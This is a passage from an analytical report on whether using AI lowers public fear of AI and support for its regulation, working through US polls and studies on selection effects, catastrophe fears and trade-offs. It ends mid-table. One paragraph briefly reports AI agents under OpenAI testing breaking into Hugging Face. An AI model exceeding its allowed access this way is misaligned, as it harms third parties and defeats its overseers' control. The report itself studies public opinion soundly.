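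Older people are also less sure how AI will affect them personally. In Pew's survey, 29% of the oldest group did not know, compared with 12% of the youngest. Some of the undecided older people may become pessimistic as they hear more about AI, since awareness could raise fear even if use lowers it. Age makes little difference to views on the speed of AI's development, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying it is advancing too quickly.

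### Separating the effect of use from selection

The gap between users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = effect of use + selection effect

To be more exact, let F1 be the share of a group who expect harm if they use AI, and F0 the share who expect it if they don't. Then

F1(users) − F0(non-users) = [F1(users) − F0(users)] + [F0(users) − F0(non-users)]

A poll measures how much users and non-users fear AI. To tell whether using AI made users less afraid, researchers also need to know how afraid those users would be if they had never started. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it.

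AI users can be less likely than non-users to expect harm from AI even if using it changes nobody's mind. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults where nobody has used AI, half like new gadgets and half dislike them. Of those who like gadgets, 20% expect AI to do harm, compared with 60% of those who dislike them. When AI becomes available, 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second start using it. Of these 500 users, 80 + 60 = 140 (28%) already expected harm. Of the 500 non-users, 20 + 240 = 260 (52%) expect harm. A poll would find a gap of 24 points, nearly the same as Annenberg's.

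Now suppose that using AI reassures 25 of the 140 worried users. The share of users expecting harm falls to 23%, and the gap between users and non-users grows to 29 points, of which 5 come from use and 24 from selection. Suppose instead that using AI alarms 30 users who had been calm. Then 34% of users expect harm, which is still 18 points lower than among non-users. The poll would show users as less afraid than non-users even though using AI had made them more afraid.

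Selection also continues after people start using AI. Someone who tries a chatbot, dislikes it and gives up will count as a non-user in the next poll. The remaining users will then look more content, again without anyone having become less afraid.

### Comparing users with similar non-users

Comparing people who are otherwise alike can reduce the selection effect. Rafe and Das (2026) did this in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, using data on 4,538 adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. They used an ordered logit model, a regression for ranked answers, which here were five options from a very positive to a very negative effect of AI. The model controlled for age, gender, race, education, income, region, type of area and political ideology.

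Compared with non-users, people who had used generative AI had 0.58 times the odds of giving a more negative answer (coefficient −0.539; e^−0.539 ≈ 0.58). If there were really no difference, a result at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001). If half of the non-users in some group expected a negative effect, the model would predict about 37% among otherwise similar users. Women were more negative than men by almost as much (coefficient 0.472).

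So the gap is not only due to users being younger, richer or better educated. But the model cannot account for anything Pew did not ask about, such as a liking for gadgets. Rafe and Das call their analysis exploratory and non-causal, and say their data fit equally well whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimistic people take up AI. They also left out Pew's survey weights, so the coefficient describes the sample better than the country.

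Trends over time offer a rough check. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. If use caused all of a 25-point gap between users and non-users in expecting harm, that increase would lower the share expecting harm by five or six points. Over the same period, the share of Americans angry about AI instead rose from 19% to 30%, and confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Anger is a different measure from expected harm, and other events may also have affected opinion. Still, if use does reassure people, its effect was too weak to outweigh the bad news.

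### Following the same people

Surveys that return to the same people, as Annenberg's does, can remove differences that do not change, such as a lifelong liking for gadgets. The useful comparison is

effect of use ≈ (change in fear among people who started using AI) − (change in fear among people who stayed non-users)

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of news that reaches both groups equally, but not the influence of events that happen to new users in particular, such as starting a new job.

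Annenberg has the data to compare people who took up AI with people who didn't, but its report does not make this comparison. Many of the people it interviewed twice changed how often they used AI, since the correlation between their two answers about use was only 0.66. The correlation for the expected effect of AI on the country was 0.64. The report gives only the average change for the whole panel, a fall of 1.4 points in the share expecting a negative effect, with a margin of about 3.7 points either way.

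Between spring and summer, the gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points to 25, while opinion in the panel as a whole barely moved. Non-users also rose from 16% to 21% of adults. This pattern hints at selection, since it would appear if people who had become pessimistic about AI stopped using it. It could also be due to chance, because the margin of error on such a change is up to 14 points.

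In Gallup's surveys of young people, AI use was flat between 2025 and 2026, but the share excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share hopeful about it fell from 27% to 18%. The drops were larger among daily users, whose excitement fell 18 points to 44% and whose hope fell 11 points to 38%, while their anxiety and anger hardly changed. The daily users of 2026 are not necessarily the same people as those of 2025, but regular use clearly did not keep young people enthusiastic. Most of the overall rise in anger must have come from those who used AI less often.

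Studies of particular groups come closer to the ideal design, though they seldom measure fear of AI in general. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times between June 2024 and December 2025 about their use of AI, their trust in it and their concerns. The study tests how the students' average answers changed over time. DeepSeek's chatbot came out in the middle of that period, so a change in average concern could reflect excitement about DeepSeek as easily as the students' own experience.

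A transport department in one US state surveyed its staff before they received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and again in their eighth week of using it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) explains that the first survey covered employees' expectations and the second their experiences, so the researchers treat the two as parallel rather than identical measures. A fall in the scores could mean that Copilot disappointed people, or only that people rate what they have experienced more soberly than what they expect.

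A diary study of Chinese design students suggests that AI use and confidence can influence each other. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, students reported their AI use and their confidence in their own learning on 14 teaching days. Using AI more than usual on one day predicted slightly more confidence on the next (a coefficient of 0.043), and being more confident than usual predicted slightly more use (0.059). These effects are tiny and concern confidence, not fear. A single survey of these students would have shown that use and confidence go together, but not which came first.

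### Experiments that assign AI use

Random assignment removes the selection effect, because people who already like technology are no more likely than others to be assigned to use AI. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, recruited 680 US adults in January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned groups of five participants to one of five conditions. Every group held three ten-minute online discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. One condition had no AI. The other four each offered one tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

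Participants rated the same seven statements about AI on social media before and after the discussions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Comfort with AI on social media rose by 0.41 points more among people who could chat with the assistant than in the group without AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.64). It rose by 0.25 points more among those who picked from AI-written replies. The other two tools made no clear difference to comfort. People with the chat assistant also came to see AI content as more accurate and reliable, by 0.26 points, but no tool changed agreement that AI should be regulated.

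Of the 28 comparisons (four tools by seven statements), five had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. Only the increase in comfort among those who used the chat assistant remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Five people also shared each conversation and could influence one another, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty somewhat.

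This is the best evidence that using AI can itself change attitudes, but it covers only a narrow attitude and a short time. Møller and colleagues questioned participants straight after half an hour of discussion and did not ask again weeks later. They had also instructed the assistant to be highly engaging. Many participants had probably used ChatGPT before, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone uses AI for the first time.

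Participants also disliked some of the AI's effects on their discussions. Posts drew more "dislike" reactions in all four AI conditions than in the group without AI. People with the chat assistant, whose comfort with AI rose the most, rated others' comments as less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did. Annenberg's heavy users have similarly mixed views. They expect AI to help with learning but are as worried as anyone about privacy and jobs.

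*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested what happens when users see AI's faults more clearly. It showed people warnings about risks while they used chatbots and surveyed them in two successive weeks. Participants came to think the chatbots' answers were correct less often, but their overall trust in chatbots did not show a corresponding change. In a follow-up with 45 of them, 13 said they had kept their existing view of how trustworthy chatbots are. People can apparently become more careful with individual answers without changing their overall view of AI.

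An experiment on fear of AI itself would have to be much larger than the one by Møller and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) × (1 − r²) / d²

people, where p is the share who expect harm and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. Taking p as 40%, r as Annenberg's 0.64 and d as five percentage points, n comes to about 890. With the 135 or so people that Møller and colleagues had in each condition, only an effect of 13 points or more would reliably show up. Researchers could give a random half of willing non-users a paid subscription for six months and question both halves before and after. That would show what AI does to people who are willing to try it, though not to those who refuse.

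Schools may offer a cheaper way to test whether using AI reduces fear of it. Gallup found that the share of American school students who could access AI tools from school computers rose from 36% to 49% between 2025 and 2026. A school that opens access does so for eager and reluctant students alike, so comparing how students' fears changed in schools that did and did not open access would remove much of the selection effect.

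### Compulsory use, bad experiences and avoidance

Not everyone who uses AI chose to. In Rutgers's survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. Workers who have to use AI are less likely to have started out as enthusiasts, which should shrink the gap between users and non-users. This may be one reason Rutgers's daily users are about as worried as everyone else. Compulsory use could also cause resentment, particularly among people who suspect they are helping to train their replacements. Among employed people aged 14 to 29 in Gallup's survey, the share who thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

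Comparing people required to use AI with people who choose to would be informative, but less conclusive than an experiment. Employers tend to require AI where it works well, as in programming, so workers who have to use it may also see it at its best.

Voluntary users have bad experiences too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 51% of chatbot users said they had felt lazy or taken easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Most also reported good experiences, such as learning something new, and weekly use among all adults had grown from 52% to 65% since early 2025. These users kept using chatbots despite their misgivings, and people who had worse experiences and quit would be missing from the figures.

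In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), an online survey in which 93% of participants used generative AI, users were overwhelmingly positive about its abilities and impact, while most of the few non-users had a poor opinion of both. Users were also much more likely to recall a good experience with AI, and non-users seldom recalled any experience at all. Good first-hand experience could explain the difference in opinion, but it could also be that people with a low opinion of AI have little reason to seek out good experiences with it.

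Fear keeps some people from trying AI. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* explains this with a theory of stress, under which people avoid AI if they see it as a threat to their independence or professional identity and doubt they can cope with it. Surveys of students are consistent with that. In *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, nursing students who did not use AI scored about 4 points higher, or a little under half a standard deviation, on an anxiety scale running from 21 to 105, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and attitude. The study deserves some caution, because its table gives an average of 25.7 for worry about job losses on a subscale with a stated maximum of 25.

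*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* links higher AI anxiety to a weaker intention to use AI, with an indirect effect of −0.20. The researchers assumed the direction of that effect by building a model in which anxiety shapes attitudes and attitudes shape use. The model also has attitudes influencing how much experience a trainee already has, which makes sense only if the attitudes came first. Like the survey of nursing students, this study questioned people once, so its data would look much the same if lack of experience caused the anxiety.

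As access to AI spreads, not using it is more likely to be a choice. When few people had access to a chatbot, non-users could have held any view of AI. Most young Americans can now use one for free, and the 19% of Gallup's respondents who never do are mostly anxious and angry about AI. Many of them may be refusing it on principle, so a free trial might not change their minds.

### Fear of catastrophe

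All of this evidence concerns AI's everyday effects or general feelings about it, but safety governance depends more on whether people fear a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

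People can worry about human survival and still expect AI to be useful to them. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 20% of Americans must be concerned about human survival without expecting AI to do them more harm than good day to day.

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe must also use AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 79% of adults had used AI in the past month. Even if all of the other 21% were among the 73% of adults who are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, the remaining 52 points would have to come from users. So at least about two-thirds of users (52 out of 79, or 66%) share this concern, assuming that the two surveys describe the same population. Because this calculation counts anyone who used AI even once in the month, heavy users could be much less concerned.

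Ordinary use gives people little reason to revise this fear. Someone whose chatbot has planned a hundred dinners without trouble has learned that it is helpful, but almost nothing about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. Unpleasant contact with AI may affect this fear more. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a small study, found that people with more frequent unpleasant exposure to AI scored higher on one of four kinds of AI anxiety, which includes worry about AI getting out of control (a correlation of 0.24). The correlations with the other three, such as anxiety about being replaced, were below 0.1. The study measured exposure and anxiety at about the same time, so anxious people may instead have noticed or remembered more unpleasant encounters.

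Politics seems to have changed fear of AI catastrophe more than using AI has. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its polls from 2023 and 2026. Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Differences in use cannot explain this, since Annenberg finds that Democrats and Republicans use AI almost equally: 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans are heavy users, and 20% and 19% are non-users. Use spread widely in both parties over those three years, but conservatives' concern barely changed.

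## How use affects support for regulation

Heavy AI users are much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but they want it regulated almost as much. In summer 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table shows their answers and the share of each group who expected AI to affect the country negatively.

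| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 71% | 70% | 63% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% | 22% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively | 54% | 40% | 29% | 39% |

Non-users and heavy users are 25 points apart on harm but only 8 points apart on whether the government has done too little, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Heavy users are clearly more likely to be satisfied with what the government has done, but no keener on deregulation. Only 6% of them think it has done too much, about half the share among non-users. The share answering "too little" exceeds the share answering "too much" by a similar margin in all three groups, at 58 points among non-users, 62 among light users and 57 among heavy users.

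Other pollsters find the same small difference. In October 2026, 66% of all adults, 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved AI told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans from the same month, in which 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users said the government was doing too little. The share was highest, at 84%, among people who used AI less than once a month, so support does not fall steadily as use rises.

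Party usually matters more than use. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little, and the gap was 18 points in the survey that Millman describes. The exception is the Rutgers survey, in which respondents chose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. In that survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans chose strict regulation.

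Many heavy users of AI want more regulation but don't expect AI to do the country more harm than good. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of them said the government had done too little and 29% expected a negative effect, so at least 34% wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect. That is more than half of the heavy users who wanted more regulation. Among non-users the minimum is 17%, or about a quarter of those who wanted more regulation. Heavy users may be thinking of particular harms, since they worry about privacy and jobs as much as anyone.

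### What would happen if everyone used AI heavily

The national figure is an average of the three groups, weighted by size. Annenberg counted 21% of adults as non-users, 45% as light users and 34% as heavy users, so

0.21 × 71 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63 ≈ 68

which matches the published 68%. The same weights applied to the last row of the table give 39% expecting harm, also as published.

If every adult answered as heavy users do today, the share saying that the government has done too little would fall from 68% to 63%, and the share expecting harm would fall from 39% to 29%. Pessimism would drop by a quarter and demand for regulation by about 7%, leaving a clear majority who want more regulation.

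This calculation assumes that use causes the whole difference between the groups. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, so in this respect the example probably exaggerates the effect of use. If use caused only half of the difference, support would fall to about 65%.

It also assumes that new heavy users would come to think like current ones, which may not be true of people whose employers make them use AI.

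The third assumption is that nothing else changes as use spreads. Today's heavy users live in a country where a third of adults use AI heavily. If everyone did, AI would presumably take over more jobs and scammers would have more opportunities, and heavy users' opinions might shift. Respondents are also judging what the government has done so far, so if Congress passed a strict law, the share answering "too little" would fall even if nobody's idea of the right amount of regulation had changed.

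Recent trends don't suggest that using AI reduces support for regulation. The share wanting more regulation in Navigator's polls rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, while Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the United States also rose. In Annenberg's panel, support rose from 65% in spring to 68% in summer while heavy use fell. If each group of users had kept its spring level of support, the change in the mix of users would have raised overall support by only about one point. Chance could explain the rest, since the margin of error on the change was nearly five points.

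### Whom users trust to regulate

Use seems to matter more when pollsters ask who should make the rules. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a May poll in which the research company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whose judgment on regulating AI they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive's or their member of Congress's. The member of Congress led by 34% to 26% among all adults, but the chief executive led by 44% to 34% among the 18% who used AI several times a day.

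In the poll, 34% of all adults and 34% of the heaviest users chose Congress, but 40% of all adults were unsure, compared with 22% of the heaviest users. Among everyone except the heaviest users, 22% chose the chief executive, 34% chose Congress and 44% were unsure. So the poll offers no evidence that heavy use turns people against Congress. Heavy users more often have an opinion, and the additional opinions favor the companies.

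The ten-point lead itself is shaky. Eighteen percent of 1,501 is about 270 people, and for a lead within one group the margin of error is

1.96 × √((0.44 + 0.34 − 0.10²) / 270) ≈ 10.5 points

even before any allowance for weighting. The Washington AI Network is not a neutral party either. It released the findings on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI. It also gives the detailed breakdowns only to journalists who ask, so other researchers cannot check how the heaviest users differ from everyone else in age, income or party.

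Two-thirds of the heaviest AI users in the Morning Consult poll supported a local AI data center, but a stronger survey found much less support. In Annenberg's probability sample, 26% of heavy users supported new data centers in their area in the spring, and 17% in the summer. Annenberg defines heavy use more broadly, but even if all the supporters in that group used AI almost every day, support among almost-daily users would be at most 45% in the spring and 36% in the summer. Question wording may explain part of the discrepancy, as may careless respondents if Morning Consult's online sample came from a volunteer panel.

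In the October survey that Millman describes, most daily AI users did not trust big technology companies to act in society's interest on data centers, but they were slightly less negative than other Americans about both those companies and the national government. Daily users may simply be a little more trusting in general.

A choice between a chief executive and a member of Congress also leaves out the regulators people like best. When Navigator let respondents pick up to three from a list, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organization were each chosen by 21%. Among the Morning Consult respondents, 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress.

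Low trust in government has not so far weakened the demand for rules. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Large majorities still want the government to do more, perhaps because they see no one else who could do it.

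Heavy AI users also have a clearer preference for national rules than non-users. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of heavy users and 38% of non-users wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, while 15% and 20% preferred the states. Non-users were more often unsure (42% against 28%). Among people with an opinion, about 79% of heavy users chose the federal government, compared with about 66% of non-users. AI companies have often argued for one set of national rules instead of fifty state ones, and these results suggest some sympathy for that position. But people can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state laws. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a June 2026 poll, found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its choice of proposals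 deserves the same caution as the gala's sponsors.

### Slowing or banning development

People can say they want the government to do more about AI without committing to much. Researchers have also asked about measures that would slow or restrict AI, and some have tested whether exposure predicts the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 US adults from commercial online panels between May and July 2023. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

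The slowdown score combined responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban score combined responses to three statements about a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centers large enough to train it, and a global ban on AI that can feel. The average slowdown score was 4.79 and the average ban score was 4.71, both somewhat above the neutral point of 4. Exposure was the average of two answers, each from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), about how often people encountered AI systems and how often they came across news or stories about AI.

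Bullock and colleagues then ran regressions in three steps, adding factors each time. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A coefficient of −0.16 means that people one standard deviation higher in exposure score 0.16 standard deviations lower in support, when the other factors in the model are held constant.

| Factors in the model | Exposure and slowdown support | Exposure and ban support |
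|---|---|---|
| Exposure and demographics, including political orientation | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Plus trust in government, AI companies and AI | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Plus perceived risk | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The last row comes from a version of the model with a simpler measure of trust in government. The paper's main table gives 0.16 for the link between exposure and support for a slowdown at that step, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the entry repeats both numbers from the cell for trust in government.

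More exposure to AI went with slightly less support for slowing it. The coefficient of −0.16 corresponds to a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. For bans, the first-step coefficient is too close to zero to rule out chance. Perceived risk had much larger coefficients in the full model, 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for banning it.

Exposure lost its negative coefficient once trust entered the model, and the reason is instructive. People with more exposure placed more trust in AI, in AI companies and in government alike. The first two went with less support for a slowdown and the last with more. Multiplying each factor's coefficient by its correlation with exposure shows roughly how much of the overall relation it accounts for:

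0.04 + (0.23 × 0.26) − (0.27 × 0.41) − (0.37 × 0.49) ≈ −0.19

Trust in AI contributes −0.18 to the correlation between exposure and support for a slowdown, trust in companies −0.11, and trust in government +0.06. These add up to −0.23, compared with an actual correlation of −0.21, and demographic differences account for most of the 0.02 difference.

This could mean that using AI builds trust, which makes a slowdown seem unnecessary, or only that people who trust AI use it more. A single survey cannot show which. The exposure score also gives equal weight to using AI and to seeing news about it. The data are more than three years old, from when far fewer Americans had used a chatbot.

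*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a later survey, which asked 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI that could feel and perceive. Two-thirds wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% agreed that governments should ban them, and 41% disagreed. People who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning or discouraging the development of such systems. In the AIMS data, by contrast, a global ban on AI that can feel was the most popular of the three bans. Support for bans evidently depends a great deal on how researchers ask the question, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

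### Hearing about AI and knowing about it

Awareness of AI may be associated with more support for regulation, even where use is associated with slightly less. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with a probability sample of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Ninety percent thought there should be legal requirements for AI, including 92% of those who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media and 82% of those who had not.

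Cremaschi and co-authors built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link variables and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. An algorithm chose the arrows that best fitted the data. It could draw an arrow from media exposure to opinions on regulation, but the researchers had ruled out the reverse in advance. The model therefore cannot show whether news makes people want rules or whether people who want rules notice the news.

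Cremaschi and colleagues also estimate how much each factor matters, using the share of the variation in answers that disappears once that factor is known. They put it at 32.9% for people's view of the EU rules, 13.4% for voting intention and 12.3% for media exposure, while interest in AI and feeling informed about it come to 0.5% each. The order is believable, but the sizes are not. With a yes-or-no answer and a yes-or-no factor, their formula becomes

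share = m(1 − m)(p₁ − p₀)² / p(1 − p)

where m is the proportion exposed to media coverage, p₁ and p₀ are support with and without it, and p is support overall. The study's figures imply that m is about 0.80, so the share is 0.16 × 0.097² / 0.09, or 1.7%. The same check gives about 4.5% for views of the EU rules and 1.8% for voting intention. All three published figures are roughly seven times too large, probably because of some rescaling.

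The corrected numbers fit the data better, because when nine people in ten agree, there is little disagreement left to explain. Even among Germans who found the EU's rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. The model also predicts somewhat less support among people with little education, no interest in AI and no recent contact with it. They may resemble the American non-users who think the government has already done too much.

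*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-country study, found that support for regulating AI is higher among people who know more about it and among those who see it as a high risk. Trust in government, trust in technology firms and political ideology made no clear difference. This conflicts with the AIMS results on trust, perhaps because supporting regulation in general is a smaller commitment than supporting a slowdown or a ban.

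Knowledge of AI and use of AI can be related to support for regulation in opposite ways, because people learn little about AI by using it. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

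### Whether support for "regulation" means support for safety rules

A skeptic could accept these figures and still doubt that they matter. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that the government should regulate AI more, and because "regulate" is so broad, their agreement may have little to do with safety. The small gap between users and non-users might then only mean that both groups like the general idea of regulation.

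The polls of autumn 2026 included more specific questions. Labow describes the AP-NORC survey, which polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September. The Quinnipiac University Poll appeared in the same week. The table lists their results alongside those of the more general polls. A dash means that the pollster's summary gives no comparable figure.

| Pollster | What respondents supported | For | Against |
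|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | Keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority | about 80% | – |
| University of Southern California (Millman) | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | – |
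| Annenberg | Government has done too little, not too much | 68% | 8% |
| Navigator Research | More regulation, not less | 66% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | AI is developing too fast, not too slowly | 64% | 8% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation, not minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

The skeptic is partly right. Support is highest on questions that only asked respondents to approve of something and lowest on those that asked them to turn down an attractive alternative. The 32-point gap between the top and bottom rows is four times Annenberg's gap between non-users and heavy users. But even the least favorable question produced a majority of more than two to one. Opinion on the speed of development also looks steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February 2026, almost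 the same as AP-NORC's figure seven months later.

Two of the questions concern safety directly. One covers independent standards for AI developers, which are close to what safety advocates propose, and the other covers keeping AI under human control, which is their central aim. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that only about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

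Quinnipiac's question about standards does mention a drawback, slower development, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would see that as a benefit. Even if all of the 64% who think so in the AP-NORC poll were among the 86% who support standards, another 22% of adults would support standards without thinking AI is moving too fast. So if the two polls describe the same population, at least six in ten of the 36% who don't think AI is moving too fast would accept slower development for the sake of safety standards.

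The AI Policy Institute had voters choose between policies, and they picked mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were an option. This tests support better than asking voters whether they approve of a policy, although the institute wrote the alternatives.

Stronger measures get less support when people can choose milder ones. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until companies could prove their systems safe. In 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The questions were worded differently and asked a year apart, but many people who would support a pause if asked only about that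 probably prefer a milder measure when one is offered.

The clearest evidence on how trade-offs affect support comes from a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, described in Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. In early 2026, 2,036 people rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, reconsidered them in light of trade-offs such as legal risks for companies or expense for taxpayers, and then chose between competing positions. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up some control. Child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities despite their trade-offs. Americans seem more willing to impose burdens on AI companies than to accept limits on their own country, which is a problem for any safety rule that depends on other governments.

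A delayed model would inconvenience heavy users most, but Fathom's published results do not separate them from other people. National totals still imply a minimum level of support among them. Annenberg counts 34% of adults as heavy users, and 14% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll did not support independent safety standards. Even if all of that 14% were heavy users, 20 of the 34 points would remain, so at least 59% of heavy users would support the standards, provided that the two samples are comparable.

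For slowing or stopping development, which 77% wanted, the same calculation shows only that at least about a third of heavy users are in favor. The actual share is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that nearly everyone who opposes a slowdown is a heavy user, and exposure was only weakly related to support for a slowdown in the AIMS data. But those data are from 2023, when hardly anyone had an AI agent doing part of their job.

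## Why broad support does not become law

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and heavy users are almost as likely to want it as non-users, yet Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. For public support to affect legislation, voters have to care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it, someone has to organize them, and they have to believe the government is capable of regulating AI. Their party also has to want the law, or at least not oppose it. Exposure to AI affects some of these conditions but has little effect on others.

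### How much weight voters give AI

When Navigator Research asked Americans in December 2025 to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue on the list grew as much this year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care.

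In the population as a whole, 66% of adults want more AI regulation and 21% put AI among their top five issues. If the two were unrelated, about 14% of adults would do both. Fewer still would choose a candidate on that basis, because an issue can easily make someone's top five without deciding their vote. Only 12% of adults want less regulation, so by the same calculation between 2% and 3% would want less and put AI in their top five. Serious resistance to a safety law therefore has to come from somewhere other than the voters.

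AI's rise sped up in late summer. The share grew by four points in the eight months to August, then by five points in each of the next two months. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 12% in October, so about nine of the fourteen points were growth beyond the earlier trend. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, each five-point rise has a margin of error of about three points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

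Alarming news is a better explanation. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the evaluation organization METR published an investigation in August. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. The resignation fits the timing better than the break-in does, because the August poll came after the break-in and still found only 11%.

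But the same weeks were the most intense of an election campaign in which candidates attacked each other over data centers. Navigator did not ask people why they had chosen AI. When it asked for their top two concerns, 44% picked safety and security, a category that combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons. People worried only about scams could have picked it too. The incidents probably account for part of the extra nine points, but there is no good way to tell how much.

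Whatever caused the surge, it changed how much people cared about the issue more than what they wanted done. In a September survey of 1,074 likely voters, reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% thought the government needed to regulate AI. The share was 61% in March, and the difference is within the margin of error.

People who use AI more also tend to hear more about it. In summer 2026, 65% of heavy users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, compared with 33% of light users and 26% of non-users. News of a break-in or a resignation is likely to reach heavy users first and may not reach many non-users. Heavy users could therefore be the people most likely to press politicians about AI safety, even though they are less pessimistic about AI. A breakdown of Navigator's results on priorities by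 AI use would test this, but Navigator has not published one.

### Who has a reason to organize

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) why popular policies often lose. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people, who have reason to organize, or are spread thinly over many, who do not.

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
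|---|---|---|
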